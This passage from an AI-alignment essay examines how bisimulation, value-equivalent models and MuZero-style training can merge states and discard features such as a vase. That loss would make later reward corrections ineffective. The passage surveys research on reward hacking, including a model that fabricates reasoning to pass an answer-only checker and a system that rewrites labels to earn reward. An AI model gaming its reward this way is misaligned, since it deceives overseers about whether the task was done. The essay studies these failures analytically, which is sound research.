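Under R, the flipping model predicts the correct value for the two policies that ignore the vase but not for the one that responds to it, so a test over all deterministic policies would reject the model. But a robot that learns from R has no reason to respond to the vase, and a robot that uses φ can't. If Π contains only the policies such a robot would follow, the flipping model passes the test.

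The error matters once somebody corrects the reward from R to R_H. The model then underestimates the penalty for always taking the short route. It also makes any precaution in the hallway look pointless, because in the model the vase's condition depends on a coin toss, whatever the robot does.

Training on many rewards can remove this freedom. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) proves that values for a rich enough set of goals determine the true transitions. A set is not rich enough if two states have the same reward and value for every goal in it, as the two B states do under R.

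### Allowing for error

Trained models rarely match the environment exactly. In 2022, Grimm, Barreto and Singh, in *Approximate Value Equivalence*, let the two sides of the test differ by up to ε in any state, and let the test compare the results of k updates in a row. Suppose Π contains all policies, and F contains an estimate of each policy's value that is wrong by at most η. An agent that plans perfectly in the learned model then loses at most

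loss ≤ 2 (ε + 2γ^k η) / (1 − γ^k)

With γ = 0.9 and both errors at 0.01, the bound is 0.56 for one update and about 0.11 for five, although keeping the error that small over five steps is harder. For other choices of F, the bound depends on how closely combinations of functions in F can approximate the true value functions.

As with approximate homomorphisms, the bound limits only the loss of training reward. If R includes the penalty of 0.01 for breaking the vase, a model can omit that penalty and still be within a tolerance of 0.01.

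Grimm and colleagues also varied the number of functions a model had to match. They trained models of different capacities in the four-room grid, using up to 19 random functions. Some low-capacity models planned better when they had fewer functions to match. So adding functions to F to make a small model track the vase could lower its score on the task.

### How MuZero learns its model

MuZero applies this idea on a large scale. It has three neural networks. The encoder produces a hidden state. The dynamics network takes a hidden state and an action, and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state. The prediction network takes a hidden state and returns a value and a policy.

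MuZero chooses a move by running a Monte Carlo tree search. It encodes the current observation as a hidden state and grows a tree of possible action sequences from that state. The dynamics network computes each new hidden state, and the prediction network estimates its value and which actions are worth trying next. The agent favours the actions that the search visited most. Schrittwieser and colleagues ran 800 search simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari games.

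For training, MuZero takes a stretch of real play from memory, encodes the observation at its start, and feeds the actions that the agent really took into the dynamics network, five steps deep. The loss adds up the errors at every step k:

loss = Σ [ ℓ_r(u, r) + ℓ_v(z, v) + ℓ_p(π, p) ] + c‖θ‖²

| Term | What the model predicts at step k | What the term compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ_r | The reward r | The reward u that the agent received |
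| ℓ_v | The value v | In Atari, the next several real rewards plus the search's later estimate of value; in board games, the final result |
| ℓ_p | The policy p | The share of visits that each action received in the search at that point |
| c‖θ‖² | Nothing | Nothing; it keeps the network's weights θ small |

All the targets come from reward, including the policy target, which comes from a search that prefers actions that lead to reward. No term in the loss compares a predicted hidden state with an observation, or with the encoding of one. If a MuZero robot replays the long route from A, its targets are the same whether the vase is intact or broken, so the loss does not penalize an encoder that gives both scenes the same hidden state.

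In 2021, Grimm and colleagues proved that, under a mild smoothness assumption, reducing a slightly simplified version of this loss also reduces the error in proper value equivalence. The result covers only the agent's current policy, while the guarantee of optimal planning requires equivalence for all deterministic policies. When they added a loss for the values of the agent's past policies, the median score across 57 Atari games improved slightly.

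Randomness causes a different problem. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, show that losses like MuZero's penalise a model for predicting varied outcomes, even when the outcomes do vary. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state worth 0 or a state worth 1. A model that correctly samples both incurs an extra penalty of 0.25, the variance of its predictions. A model that always predicts one hidden state worth 0.5 avoids the penalty, although no such state exists. The researchers correct the loss by subtracting an estimate of the variance. They also prove that a deterministic model can be enough to predict one-step values correctly in a random environment. If the short route broke the vase only half the time, such a model could predict the right average without representing either outcome.

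### How well the model predicts value

He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, tested whether MuZero's model achieves even its own objective. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, 30 on a deterministic version of the spacecraft-landing task Lunar Lander, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They then ran action sequences from states the agents had visited, in both the real environment and the learned model, and measured the gap between the two discounted sums of rewards.

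For the agent's own policy, the gap was close to zero over short horizons but grew steadily up to the longest horizons tested (ten steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, five in Breakout). The model was therefore not fully value equivalent even for the policy that collected its training data.

Unfamiliar behaviour produced larger errors. The researchers ranked every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole, and of four in the other two environments, by how likely the agent was to take it, and found larger errors for less likely sequences. They also used models from early in training to evaluate the same agent's later policies. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander the errors were large, so early models were unreliable for identifying the better policies the agent learned later. The effect was weaker in Breakout, possibly because five steps are too few for the policies' rewards to differ much.

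MuZero plays well despite these errors, partly because of how it searches. At each point in the tree it picks the action with the highest score:

score(a) = Q(a) + c × p(a) × √(total visits) / (1 + visits to a)

Q(a) is the search's current estimate of the value of action a, and p(a), the policy prior, is the probability that the prediction network gives that action. Because p(a) multiplies the second term, the search mostly tries actions the agent already favours, which are the ones the model predicts best.

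To isolate the effect of the prior, He and colleagues replaced it with equal probabilities for all actions. They also removed the value network from the search, so that good results had to come from the model. The search still worked somewhat in Cart Pole, though much less well than with a perfect model, and it failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With the prior restored, planning improved on the prior alone by a limited amount in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, and not at all in Breakout.

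These results come from three small environments without randomness and from agents trained without additional losses, so they may not carry over to other designs. But they suggest that correcting a trained agent's reward could be difficult. After such a correction, a robot that has always taken the short route would have to evaluate the long one, and its model is likely to be least accurate about routes it seldom takes. This would be a problem even if the hidden state recorded the vase perfectly.

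### Pictures of the hidden states

Value errors don't reveal what the hidden states contain. *Visualizing MuZero Models* (de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues, 2021) plots the hidden states of agents trained on MountainCar, where an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. The environment's state consists of the car's position and velocity. The paper uses a MuZero hidden state of four numbers and projects it into three dimensions.

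The encoder had recovered most of the true state space, although nothing in the loss required it to. It had distorted the space so that states the car could move between quickly lay close together. This is some evidence that training on value can preserve a lot of structure. But position and velocity both affect how soon the car reaches the top, so the experiment contained nothing like the vase, which an encoder could drop without predicting value less accurately.

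The researchers then plotted one successful drive twice, once by encoding every real observation and once by encoding only the first observation and letting the dynamics network predict the later hidden states. The two lines ran through different regions of the space, a mismatch that appeared repeatedly across their experiments. The model still worked well enough for the agents to solve the task when they saw the real state only once every ten steps. But the mismatch makes the model harder to inspect, because a predicted hidden state may look unlike the encoding of any real scene.

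*Demystifying MuZero Planning* used a decoder to turn hidden states back into images for five games. The decoded boards were clear for Go and mostly clear for Gomoku (five in a row). In the Atari games, small moving objects blurred or disappeared, and this got worse the further ahead the model predicted. The search trees for Gomoku also contained impossible positions, such as those reached by playing on after one side had won. The decoded boards for these positions were blurry, but the predicted values stayed accurate for about ten moves past the end of the game.

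These images are an imperfect record of what MuZero keeps. The decoder was trained together with the agent, which encouraged the hidden states to hold visual detail that plain MuZero might drop. The hidden states may also hold information that the images don't show. The decoded Breakout images lacked the ball, yet the agent averaged about 359 points, which would be hard without any information about where the ball was. The ball covers very few pixels, so a decoder can leave it out and still have a low error.

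### Value prediction with other losses

Newer agents often learn from value together with other signals. *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduced MR.Q, which trains its features to predict rewards and dynamics, and learns the value function and policy on top of them. *Module-Specific Training Strategies for Effective Network Scaling in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the dynamics part as self-prediction, meaning that the encoder's features must predict the features of the next state. Another loss trains them to predict whether the episode ends. These losses give the encoder something to learn from when rewards are rare, but the features may still leave out the vase, because features without it can predict their own next values perfectly.

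Training a model to reconstruct the observation more directly favors keeping the vase in its state, though the result depends on the weight of the reconstruction loss. In the Breakout experiments of *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, the decoded images were mostly wrong at weights of 15 or less and much better at 25 or more. Scores showed no clear trend as the weight changed, so a designer who looked only at the score would have no reason to choose a higher weight.

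*VPFlow* (2026) stays closer to value equivalence. The agent learns to reach goals from a fixed set of recordings, and its model may predict any state that has the same value for the goal as the true next state. A technique called flow matching keeps the agent's plans close to the recordings, which should discourage plans unlike anything in them. But if the recordings contain both intact and broken vases, the model can still predict the wrong one.

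Other designs separate predicting what will happen from estimating its value. In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026), an agent in text environments uses a world model to predict what each action will change and a separate critic, trained on real returns, to estimate what the change is worth. On one set of comparisons between actions in ScienceWorld, a simulated science lab, adding the critic's estimate raised agreement with real outcomes from 55% to 62%. The main tests used a single language model with 4 billion parameters and episodes of at most 40 steps. Because the world model learns to predict changes and not their value, its predictions could include a broken vase that the critic ignores, provided that the environment's text describes it.

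*Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) argues for predicting only the reward. Anything a world model predicts is a function of the information it received, so decisions based on its predictions can't be better than the best decisions that information allows. An ideal predictor of reward already reaches that limit. However, the proof assumes a fixed reward. Under R, a robot at A needs only the numbers 1 for the short route and 0.9 for the long one. If its owner later switches to R_H, the owner can rescore a predicted scene with a broken vase, but the number 1 contains no information about the vase.

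## The argument that merging can discard what people value

Bisimulation and value equivalence both allow a robot trained on R to lose track of the vase. The worry behind this example is more general, and it rests on four premises:

1. Training on R leads an agent to merge states when the difference between them has no effect on R, now or later.
2. No reward defined on blocks can score two states in the same block differently.
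3. The intended reward R_H does score some of the merged states differently.
4. If an agent learns and acts only on blocks, replacing R with R_H does not fix its behaviour.

If all four hold, an agent trained on an incomplete reward may be unable to do what people want, even after someone specifies it exactly.

The first premise is true by definition for the coarsest bisimulation, but it is only a tendency for other methods. A value-equivalent model or a neural encoder may leave out the vase or keep it, so only experiments on trained agents can show how often such features disappear. To examine the other premises, we can assume that an agent has merged the states and ask what follows.

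### Rewards that the blocks can express

A supported reward assigns each action the same value in all states of the same block. We can define such a reward on the blocks without losing information. Any other reward assigns some action different values in two states of the same block.

The vase example has six states and two actions, so a reward is a list of 12 numbers, one for each state-action pair. If we add two supported rewards, or multiply one by a constant, the result is still constant within each block. Supported rewards therefore form a linear subspace of the 12-dimensional space of all rewards.

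To find its dimension, take one block and one action, and consider the reward that is 1 for that action in that block and 0 everywhere else. Three blocks and two actions give six such rewards. Any supported reward is a weighted sum of these six, where each weight is the number that the reward gives to that block and action. None of the six is a weighted sum of the others, because no two of them are non-zero in the same place. In general:

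dimension of the supported rewards = number of blocks × number of actions

Here that is 6 out of 12. A reward is supported only if it satisfies six equations, one for each combination of a merged pair of states and an action. If we draw the 12 numbers independently from a continuous range, the probability that even one equation holds exactly is zero.

Rounding the rewards helps only a little. If every reward is a whole number from 0 to 9, each equation holds with probability 1/10, and all six hold about once in a million draws. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and we accept differences of up to 0.1, each pair passes with probability 0.19, and all six pass about once in 21,000 draws.

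R_H satisfies five of the six equations. It fails only for the short route at A, where it gives −4 if the vase is intact and 1 if the vase is broken. The supported reward with the smallest squared error gives −1.5 in both states, so it is off by 2.5 in each.

Supported rewards are also directly connected to bisimulation. *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls functions that are constant on each block piecewise constant, and proves that an abstraction is a bisimulation exactly when the Bellman update turns every piecewise-constant function into another one. The update here keeps a separate value for each action. Updating the function that is 0 everywhere returns the reward, so the reward must be the same across each block. Updating the function that is 1 on a block C and 0 elsewhere returns R(s, a) + γP(C | s, a), so the probability of landing in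 C must also be the same across each block. These are the two conditions for a bisimulation. Under R_H, φ fails the first condition, because updating the zero function returns R_H, which the blocks can't express.

### Why human values are not a random draw

Taken alone, the counting argument is too broad because it would be an equally strong objection to any compression. An abstraction that merges even two states would not support a random reward, even if it ignored only the position of a speck of dust.

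People are indifferent to almost every physical difference between two states of a room. Designers also choose R to agree with R_H in the situations they have thought of, so the two rewards are closely related. Both facts make R_H much more likely to be supported than a list of 12 random numbers.

Suppose a state is a list of separate facts that can occur in any combination, and φ keeps some of them. Then R_H is supported exactly when it depends only on the facts that φ keeps. So a better question is which facts people's judgements depend on, and whether R depends on them too. If φ drops one fact that R_H depends on, R_H is unsupported, even if that fact matters in only one state.

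But an unsupported reward doesn't always lead to bad behaviour. Suppose R_H subtracted 0.05, instead of 5, for breaking the vase. The blocks still couldn't express R_H, but the short route past an intact vase would be worth 0.95 and the long one 0.9. The short route would be best at both A states, so the robot would lose nothing by merging them.

Recent papers on language models disagree about whether compressing an objective into a simpler evaluation must lead to reward hacking, in which an agent scores well while failing at what people wanted. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) argues that hacking is inevitable whenever the evaluation has fewer dimensions than the true objective. It borrows from the economics of employment, where workers shift effort from tasks that are hard to measure to tasks that are easy to measure. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of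 the Task* (2026) replies that compression alone does not make hacking inevitable, because a single score can preserve the ordering that a task needs. On this view, hacking requires both a score that omits or misjudges something and an optimiser able to exploit the error.

The vase example favours the more cautious view. Merging does harm there because the faster route also breaks the vase, and the penalty for breaking it outweighs the time saved. Without that conflict, the robot could safely ignore the vase.

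### When the training reward is right

If R equals R_H, the third premise is false and the argument fails. Under R_H, partition refinement correctly keeps the two A states separate.

There is also a guarantee for approximate merging. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, consider an abstraction that merges states only if their optimal Q-values differ by at most ε for every action. An agent that plans perfectly on the blocks then loses at most

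loss ≤ 2ε / (1 − γ)²

When ε is zero, the loss is also zero, so exact merging poses little risk to a designer who has the right reward. For γ = 0.9, the bound is 200ε. Abel and colleagues scale rewards to lie between 0 and 1, so no state can be worth more than 10, and the bound is informative only if ε is below 0.05.

The reward also has to remain correct, because an abstraction built for R_H fits only the judgements in R_H. For example, the four-block version merges the two states at B and the two at G. Those blocks would be too coarse if the owner later began to care whether an intact vase was still standing at the end of the day.

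### Reasons to expect gaps

Designers rarely have the right reward, partly because some categories, such as "important side effect", depend on what people want. AI safety researchers call these categories value-laden. If a cancer drug raised a patient's thyroid-stimulating hormone and serotonin by 5% each, the first change might bother no one, while the second might noticeably affect the patient's mood. A system could predict both changes perfectly and still fail to identify the second as the one that matters.

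An heirloom vase and a cheap copy can have the same weight and shape, and break in the same way. Bisimulation will treat them alike unless the difference affects the reward R, now or later. Better predictions of how vases fall won't distinguish them. The agent could learn which vase is precious by watching how the owner treats each one, but only if its abstraction keeps information about the owner's behaviour.

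An agent can avoid only the changes it tracks, and merging is meant to reduce the number it tracks. This is a problem for a designer who tries to protect everything in the house because "any change to the house" is a simpler category than "any change the owner would mind".

#### Features that come apart after training

A reward can also become ambiguous when the world changes. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Aligned AI, calls this model splintering. The features someone used to define a goal stop occurring together, so the goal no longer has a clear meaning. In the AXRP interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he gives the example of a system that learns from pictures of faces, where every smiling face has the word "happy" written on it and every unsmiling face has the word "sad". The system's reward depends on these labels. Later it gains the ability to change the text,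 and it produces unsmiling faces with "happy" written on them.

A face can be smiling or not, and the text can say "happy" or not, so there are four possible kinds of picture. Training contains only two of them, smiling faces marked "happy" and unsmiling faces without that label. One bit is enough to predict the reward for those two kinds, and an abstraction can take that bit from the text alone. It then puts an unsmiling face marked "happy" in the same block as the smiling faces. Training would not have revealed this mistake, because expression and text predicted the reward equally well.

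Armstrong proposes that the system detect when the features are no longer correlated and generate several candidate rewards, such as one for smiles and one for the word "happy", so that people can choose between them. But if merging has left the system with only the text, the reward for smiles is unsupported, so the system can't generate it and people can't choose it.

Not every change causes this trouble. Armstrong points out that a car in a new colour is obviously still a car, and he thinks the difficulty of harder cases is mainly an experimental question. He also warns against assuming that the relevant features are obvious in advance. In a picture of two handwritten zeros, one above the other, people see two features, but every curve of each digit could be a feature that helps tell zeros from ones. Which of these features need separate treatment depends on which ones later data separates.

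#### Rewards that leave things out

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) studies when a designer can safely leave something out of a reward. The paper calls two rewards hackable if they rank at least one pair of policies in opposite orders. In its example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each reward assigns a number to each room.

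| Owner's values for attic, bedroom, kitchen | Robot's reward | Hackable? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes: the robot prefers the attic alone to the other two rooms together |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes: the robot prefers the attic and bedroom to the kitchen alone |

The first row shows that a designer can sometimes leave out a room without creating a conflict. In that case, however, the robot can earn its full reward without cleaning the kitchen. If the kitchen's state affects nothing else, a bisimulation for that reward merges a clean kitchen with a dirty one, reducing the house's eight states to four blocks. If the owner later adds the kitchen to the reward, the robot won't be tracking whether the kitchen is clean.

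Skalse and colleagues prove that safe omissions are rare if policies can choose actions at random with any probabilities. Over the set of all such policies, two rewards are hackable unless they rank every policy identically or at least one of them gives every policy the same value. The proof relies on a policy's expected return being a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. The result still holds when only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies are considered. But for any finite set of policies that don't all behave alike, there are always pairs of rewards that are safe even though they rank the policies differently and neither gives every policy the same value.

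From the result for all policies, they conclude that a reward for a narrow task cannot safely stand in for people's broader values. They caution that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition counts every reversal, however small and however unlikely the agent is to find it. It even counts a dishwashing robot's failure to solve climate change, since solving it would earn little dishwashing reward but please people a great deal. They cite experiments by other researchers in which optimising a flawed reward led to hacking in five of nine settings.

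The theorem is about rewards and applies whether or not the agent merges states. It is a reason to expect that R and R_H will conflict somewhere, but it is not evidence about what the agent represents.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) proposes that training a language model compresses complex human aims into a score that gives many different behaviours the same value. For example, a checker that looks only at the final answer gives full marks both to a model that worked the answer out and to one that guessed it and invented the reasoning. This resembles merging, but it happens in the score, so the model may still represent the difference between a valid proof and a fabricated one.

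As agents become more capable, designers may also leave a larger share of what matters out of the training reward. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* argues that the number of qualities that matter grows with the combinations of tools an agent can use (ten tools make 45 pairs), while designers add checks roughly one tool at a time.

### A robot that follows one of two people

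In one example from robotics, bisimulation leaves a person out of the abstract state. *Switching Attention in Time-Varying Environments via Bayesian Inference of Abstractions* (Booker and Majumdar, 2022) describes a robot dog that must follow whichever of two people holds a treat. The state consists of both people's positions relative to the robot. While the first person has the treat, the second person's position affects neither the reward nor the first person's movements, so bisimulation merges all states that differ only in where the second person is. If each person could be in 100 places, 10,000 states would become 100 blocks.

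Booker and Majumdar present this as a benefit because a policy that ignores the second person performs equally well when the robot's estimate of that person's position is wrong. They are right for the task as they define it, but anyone who let such a robot into a crowded room would also want it to avoid knocking people over. The abstraction would not support a reward that penalised collisions with the second person.

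Their robot has a catalogue of abstractions, one for each task or type of environment, and maintains a probability for each. When the rewards it receives don't match its current abstraction, the probabilities shift and the robot switches to a better one. This worked in simulation and on a four-legged robot. However, the signal for switching is the training reward, so if bumping into the second person doesn't change that reward, the robot gets no signal to switch. It also can switch only to an abstraction that somebody has already put in the catalogue.

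One could object that things people value usually affect the task eventually. In Booker and Majumdar's own example, the robot may need to track both people if the second starts getting in the first one's way. An exact bisimulation would then keep the second person's position.

This objection covers many cases but misses an important group, the side effects that don't prevent an agent from completing its task. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, observe that these are harder to identify than side effects that do prevent it, and that much of the research concerns this harder group. In one of their examples, a self-driving car drives fast through puddles and splashes pedestrians. Driving fast is the best policy for a car that minimises travel time, and wet pedestrians don't slow it down.

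Even when a valued feature affects the task, the abstraction may keep too little information about it. If broken glass can damage a robot's tyres, the robot must track whether a vase is broken, but not whether it was an heirloom or a cheap copy, because glass from either would do the same damage.

### What merging adds to an incomplete reward

A robot trained on R breaks the vase even if it tracks all six states. Merging causes a separate problem that appears only when somebody tries to correct the reward.

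| What the robot tracks | Reward it plans with | Route if the vase is intact | Route if the vase is broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six states | R | Short | Short |
| All six states | R_H | Long | Short |
| Three blocks | R | Short | Short |
| Three blocks | R_H, averaged over each block | Same route in both cases | Same route in both cases |

No test of the two robots' behaviour under R would distinguish them, but under R_H the six-state robot does what its owner wants, which the three-block robot can't do.

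Saisubramanian and colleagues distinguish between a robot that observes a scratch it has made on a wall but doesn't know that anyone minds, and a robot whose state representation doesn't include the scratch. Feedback can teach the first robot to avoid scratches, but the second has much less to learn from. The researchers note that state representations often include only the features relevant to the assigned task.

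Several other remedies depend on the representation in the same way. One penalises the agent for moving the world away from a baseline, and another forbids it from altering certain features without permission. In the vase example, both routes end in block G, so a penalty calculated from the final block is the same for both. The robot also can't obey a rule against altering the vase, because the vase isn't among its features.

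### Correcting the reward afterwards

Suppose the owner notices the broken vases and supplies R_H, but the robot still learns on the three blocks. The reward for an action in a block is then a weighted average over its states, and if the robot learns from experience, the weights are the shares of its visits to each state. Let p be the share of visits to A on which the vase is intact. The values at block A are then:

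short = p × (−4) + (1 − p) × 1 = 1 − 5p

long = 0.9

The two routes score the same when p is 0.02. If fewer than 2% of the vases the robot passes are intact, the short route scores higher, so the robot always takes it and breaks every intact vase in its way. Above 2%, the robot always takes the long route, even when the vase is already broken.

The threshold is 0.1 divided by the penalty, so a larger penalty lowers it. A penalty of 50, for example, would put it at 0.2%. But whatever the penalty, a robot that learns in this way will keep causing the harm if the harm is rare enough.

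The merged robot's average loss is small. Compared with a six-state robot that plans with R_H, it loses 4.9p per trip below the threshold and 0.1 × (1 − p) above it, which is never more than 0.098. No policy on the three blocks has a lower average loss, but each owner of an intact vase bears the full loss rather than the average.

The robot's own history also affects p. Suppose the only vase in a house broke on the robot's first trip, and the robot then made 99 trips past the pieces. If the designer rescores all 100 trips under R_H, p is 1% and the short route is still worth 0.95. The owner buys a new vase and the robot breaks it. That raises p to 2 in 101, just under 2%, so the robot also breaks the next replacement. The average then falls far enough for the robot to take the long route.

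#### When feedback contradicts itself

The same difficulty arises when an agent's simulator lacks a feature of the real world. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) describes a car trained in a simulator without ambulances. On real roads, the car can't distinguish a street with an ambulance from one without, although it should pull over in the first and drive on in the second. It receives contradictory feedback about what it treats as one state, and training in the simulator cannot teach it to act well in both cases.

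Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue that changing the policy for such a state can be dangerous. They train a separate model to predict which states are blind spots, so the agent can ask for help there. One report of an unacceptable action is enough to mark a state as a blind spot, but no number of good reports can rule one out, because the bad case may not have come up yet. If 1% of vases are intact, there is a 37% chance that a robot will encounter none in 100 trips.

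In tests on two games, this approach found blind spots better than simpler methods. It assumes that blind spots correlate with features available to the agent, such as a vehicle's size or colour. Our robot's blocks contain only its location, so the most it could learn is that something is sometimes wrong at A. It would have to ask for help on every trip, and if 1% of vases are intact, 99% of its questions would be unnecessary.

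#### When people give orders or demonstrations

People might correct a robot by giving it orders. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied robots that infer a person's preferences from orders and act on that estimate. If the person sometimes makes mistakes, such a robot can outperform one that follows every order, as long as its model is right. If the model lacks features that the person cares about, the robot obeys less often than it should. Irrelevant extra features make it obey more often, but it still outperforms a robot that always obeys.

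In the vase example, suppose the owner orders the short route past each of 99 broken vases and the long route around one intact vase. A robot that knows only its location sees 99 orders to take the short route and one to take the long route. The simplest explanation is that the owner prefers the short route and made one mistake, so the robot may ignore the next order to take the long one. Milli and colleagues recommend giving robots models with more features, so that any errors are on the side of obedience. This supports merging fewer states, although each additional feature increases the data an agent needs.

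Learning the whole reward from people has the same limit. *Aligning Robot and Human Representations* (2023) points out that a reward learned on an inadequate representation will lead the robot to optimise the wrong objective. In the example of the three blocks, any learned reward is supported. If the robot fits the owner's scores by least squares, it again gets the average of 1 − 5p.

A robot could still detect that something is missing. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) observes that many methods try to find which of a robot's hypotheses about the person's aims is correct, without checking whether any of them is. It proposes that the robot estimate how well its best hypothesis explains what the person does, and rely less on the input when the fit is poor. It tests this on a robot arm with both demonstrations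 and physical corrections. For the vase robot, scores of −4 and 1 for the same action in the same block would be a strong sign of a missing feature, unless the owner's scores were merely erratic, but they wouldn't identify which feature was missing.

The owner may not need to correct the robot. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe environment shaping, in which a person makes simple changes to the surroundings and the agent carries on with its task without any information about the side effects. Here the owner could put the vase in a cupboard. This works if the owner knows about the danger and can move whatever is at risk, so it would not help the pedestrians beside the puddle.

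### Relearning the abstraction

The fourth premise assumes that the agent learns and acts only on the blocks, but most agents also have their raw observations. If the robot's camera still records the vase, a designer can supply R_H and train a new abstraction from the images. The information loss is then reversible, and the argument shows only that correcting the agent takes more than changing the reward.

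Reusing the old abstraction can be worse than starting without one. *Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) tested this with a 125-state combination lock. In training, the right-hand dial made no difference to the reward, so the agent's abstraction ignored it and had only 25 states. The abstraction made learning much faster on a new lock where that dial still didn't matter, but on another lock where it did, the agent did worse than one that had never used an abstraction.

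Relearning also needs examples of the difference that the abstraction discarded. If 1% of vases are intact, the robot passes about ten of them in 1,000 trips, and it may break all ten while collecting the data unless someone intervenes. A person has to notice the harm first, because the training reward is the same whether or not the vase breaks.

How much work the correction takes therefore depends partly on what data the designer kept. If the designer kept the camera images, people can score them under R_H, and the robot can learn from vases it has already broken. If the designer kept only the sequence of blocks, the old trips contain no record of the vase, and the robot has to make new trips.

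## What trained agents have been found to keep and lose

To test directly whether trained agents lose features like the vase, one would train them on a reward that ignores some feature, correct the reward, and check whether they can still use the feature. Each experiment below tests part of this, and most also changed something else at the same time.

### Abstractions carried from one task to another

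*Reward-predictive representations generalize across tasks in reinforcement learning* (Lehnert, Littman and Frank, 2020) compared two kinds of state abstraction. A reward-maximising abstraction keeps enough information for the agent to choose the best actions. A reward-predictive abstraction keeps enough to predict the expected rewards after any sequence of actions, including bad ones, which makes it close to bisimulation.

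The simplest task is a "column world", a three-by-three grid where the agent earns 1 for stepping from the middle column into the right column. A reward-predictive abstraction merges the cells in each column, leaving three blocks. A reward-maximising abstraction can merge all nine cells, because stepping right is a best action in every cell. Averaged over the nine cells, a step to the right earns 1/3 and any other step earns nothing, so the agent still chooses to step right.

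The researchers then rewarded a different column and moved a barrier, so that the best direction now depended on the agent's column. An agent with three blocks could work out a new plan, while an agent with one block could not tell when to go left or right.

To check that this did not depend on one badly chosen abstraction, the researchers tested all 21,147 possible groupings of nine states. They scored each grouping on one task, either by the reward it earned or by how well it predicted rewards, and tried the top 5% on other tasks. They ran this test on column worlds, 100 random problems that shared a hidden grouping, and small mazes whose walls and goals moved. In all three, the groupings chosen for predicting rewards earned more on the new tasks. The advantage shrank in the mazes when the researchers allowed only three groups of states, because three groups are too few to record the agent's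 position, which it needs to know in a maze.

A further experiment used five mazes in series. Each had 200 states because of an added colour that did not affect the route. Agents could store and reuse abstractions. The reward-predictive agent learned two abstractions in the first two mazes and reused them in the other three, where it reached the goal sooner. The reward-maximising agent reused an abstraction only in the third maze, which was identical to the first.

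The same paper has a guitar task, in which an agent learns one scale and then another that starts on a different note. A guitar produces the same note at several places on the fretboard, and the reward-predictive abstraction merges those places. With it, the agent played the second scale correctly after ten episodes, before the comparison agent had learned to. The comparison agent reused successor features rather than a reward-maximising abstraction. Successor features predict how often an agent will visit each abstract state under a particular policy, so they go out of date when the policy has to change. The result shows that a grouping of states can transfer better than predictions tied to an old policy, but not how a reward-maximising abstraction would have done.

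These results favour merging states cautiously, but doing so would not protect the vase, because under R a reward-predictive abstraction of the vase example has the same three blocks as φ. Apart from the small mazes, Lehnert and colleagues built their tasks to share groupings that an agent could discover, and the colours in the five-maze series never mattered. The abstractions transferred because the details that were irrelevant in the old task were also irrelevant in each new one.

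A representation that predicts expected rewards can also leave out risk. *Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning* gives an example with two states. One leads to a steady reward of 0.5 per step, and the other leads to either 1 per step or nothing, with equal probability. The expected rewards are the same, so a reward-predictive representation can give both states the same vector, although bisimulation would separate them. Someone who minds the chance of getting nothing would want the agent to distinguish the two states.

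### When an irrelevant dial starts to matter

The combination-lock experiment, which comes from the same paper, tests what happens when the new task is no longer indifferent to the same things. The 125-state lock has three dials with five positions each. In training, the right-hand dial spins at random after every step, and the agent earns 1 for setting the other two dials to 4, which is why 25 blocks are enough. The two test locks differ in which dials matter:

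| | Dials in the combination | Dial that spins at random | Learning with the 25 blocks, compared with no abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training lock | Left and middle | Right | (The abstraction comes from this lock) |
| Test lock 1 | Left and middle | Right | Much faster |
| Test lock 2 | Left and right | Middle | Worse |

On the second test lock, the agent has to set the right-hand dial to 3, but its blocks record the position of the middle dial, which is now noise, instead of the right-hand one. The researchers also wrote a 25-block abstraction by hand that left out the middle dial instead, and the agent learned faster with it than with no abstraction. So 25 blocks were enough for the new lock, and the old abstraction failed because it kept the wrong dial.

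The experiment resembles correcting a reward, but the researchers changed the lock's mechanism as well as its reward. During training, the agent could not control the right-hand dial, whereas a robot that breaks a vase causes the change itself. The result shows how much an outdated abstraction can hurt an agent's performance, but part of that effect comes from the change in how the dials move.

Grouping states by their optimal Q-values did even worse, slowing learning on both test locks, including the one where the right-hand dial still didn't matter. A navigation experiment in the same paper shows why. The researchers compressed a grid of 100 cells into 50 blocks by merging cells with similar optimal values. Cells in different corners can have similar values if they are equally far from a goal. When the goals and barriers moved, those corners required different actions, and an agent using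 the old blocks failed to finish within 5,000 steps, while a nearly optimal agent needed at most 22.

An agent can guard against losing information it later needs by keeping the uncompressed states too. In the maze series, the agents ran one learner on each stored abstraction and another on the full states, and gave more weight to whichever suited the current maze. Lehnert, Frank and Littman (2022) extended reward-predictive abstractions to neural networks and visual tasks in *Reward-Predictive Clustering*, using a procedure that starts with a single cluster and splits it, much like partition refinement. They too expect an agent to relearn from its original observations when a later task needs different information.

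### What Othello networks know about the board

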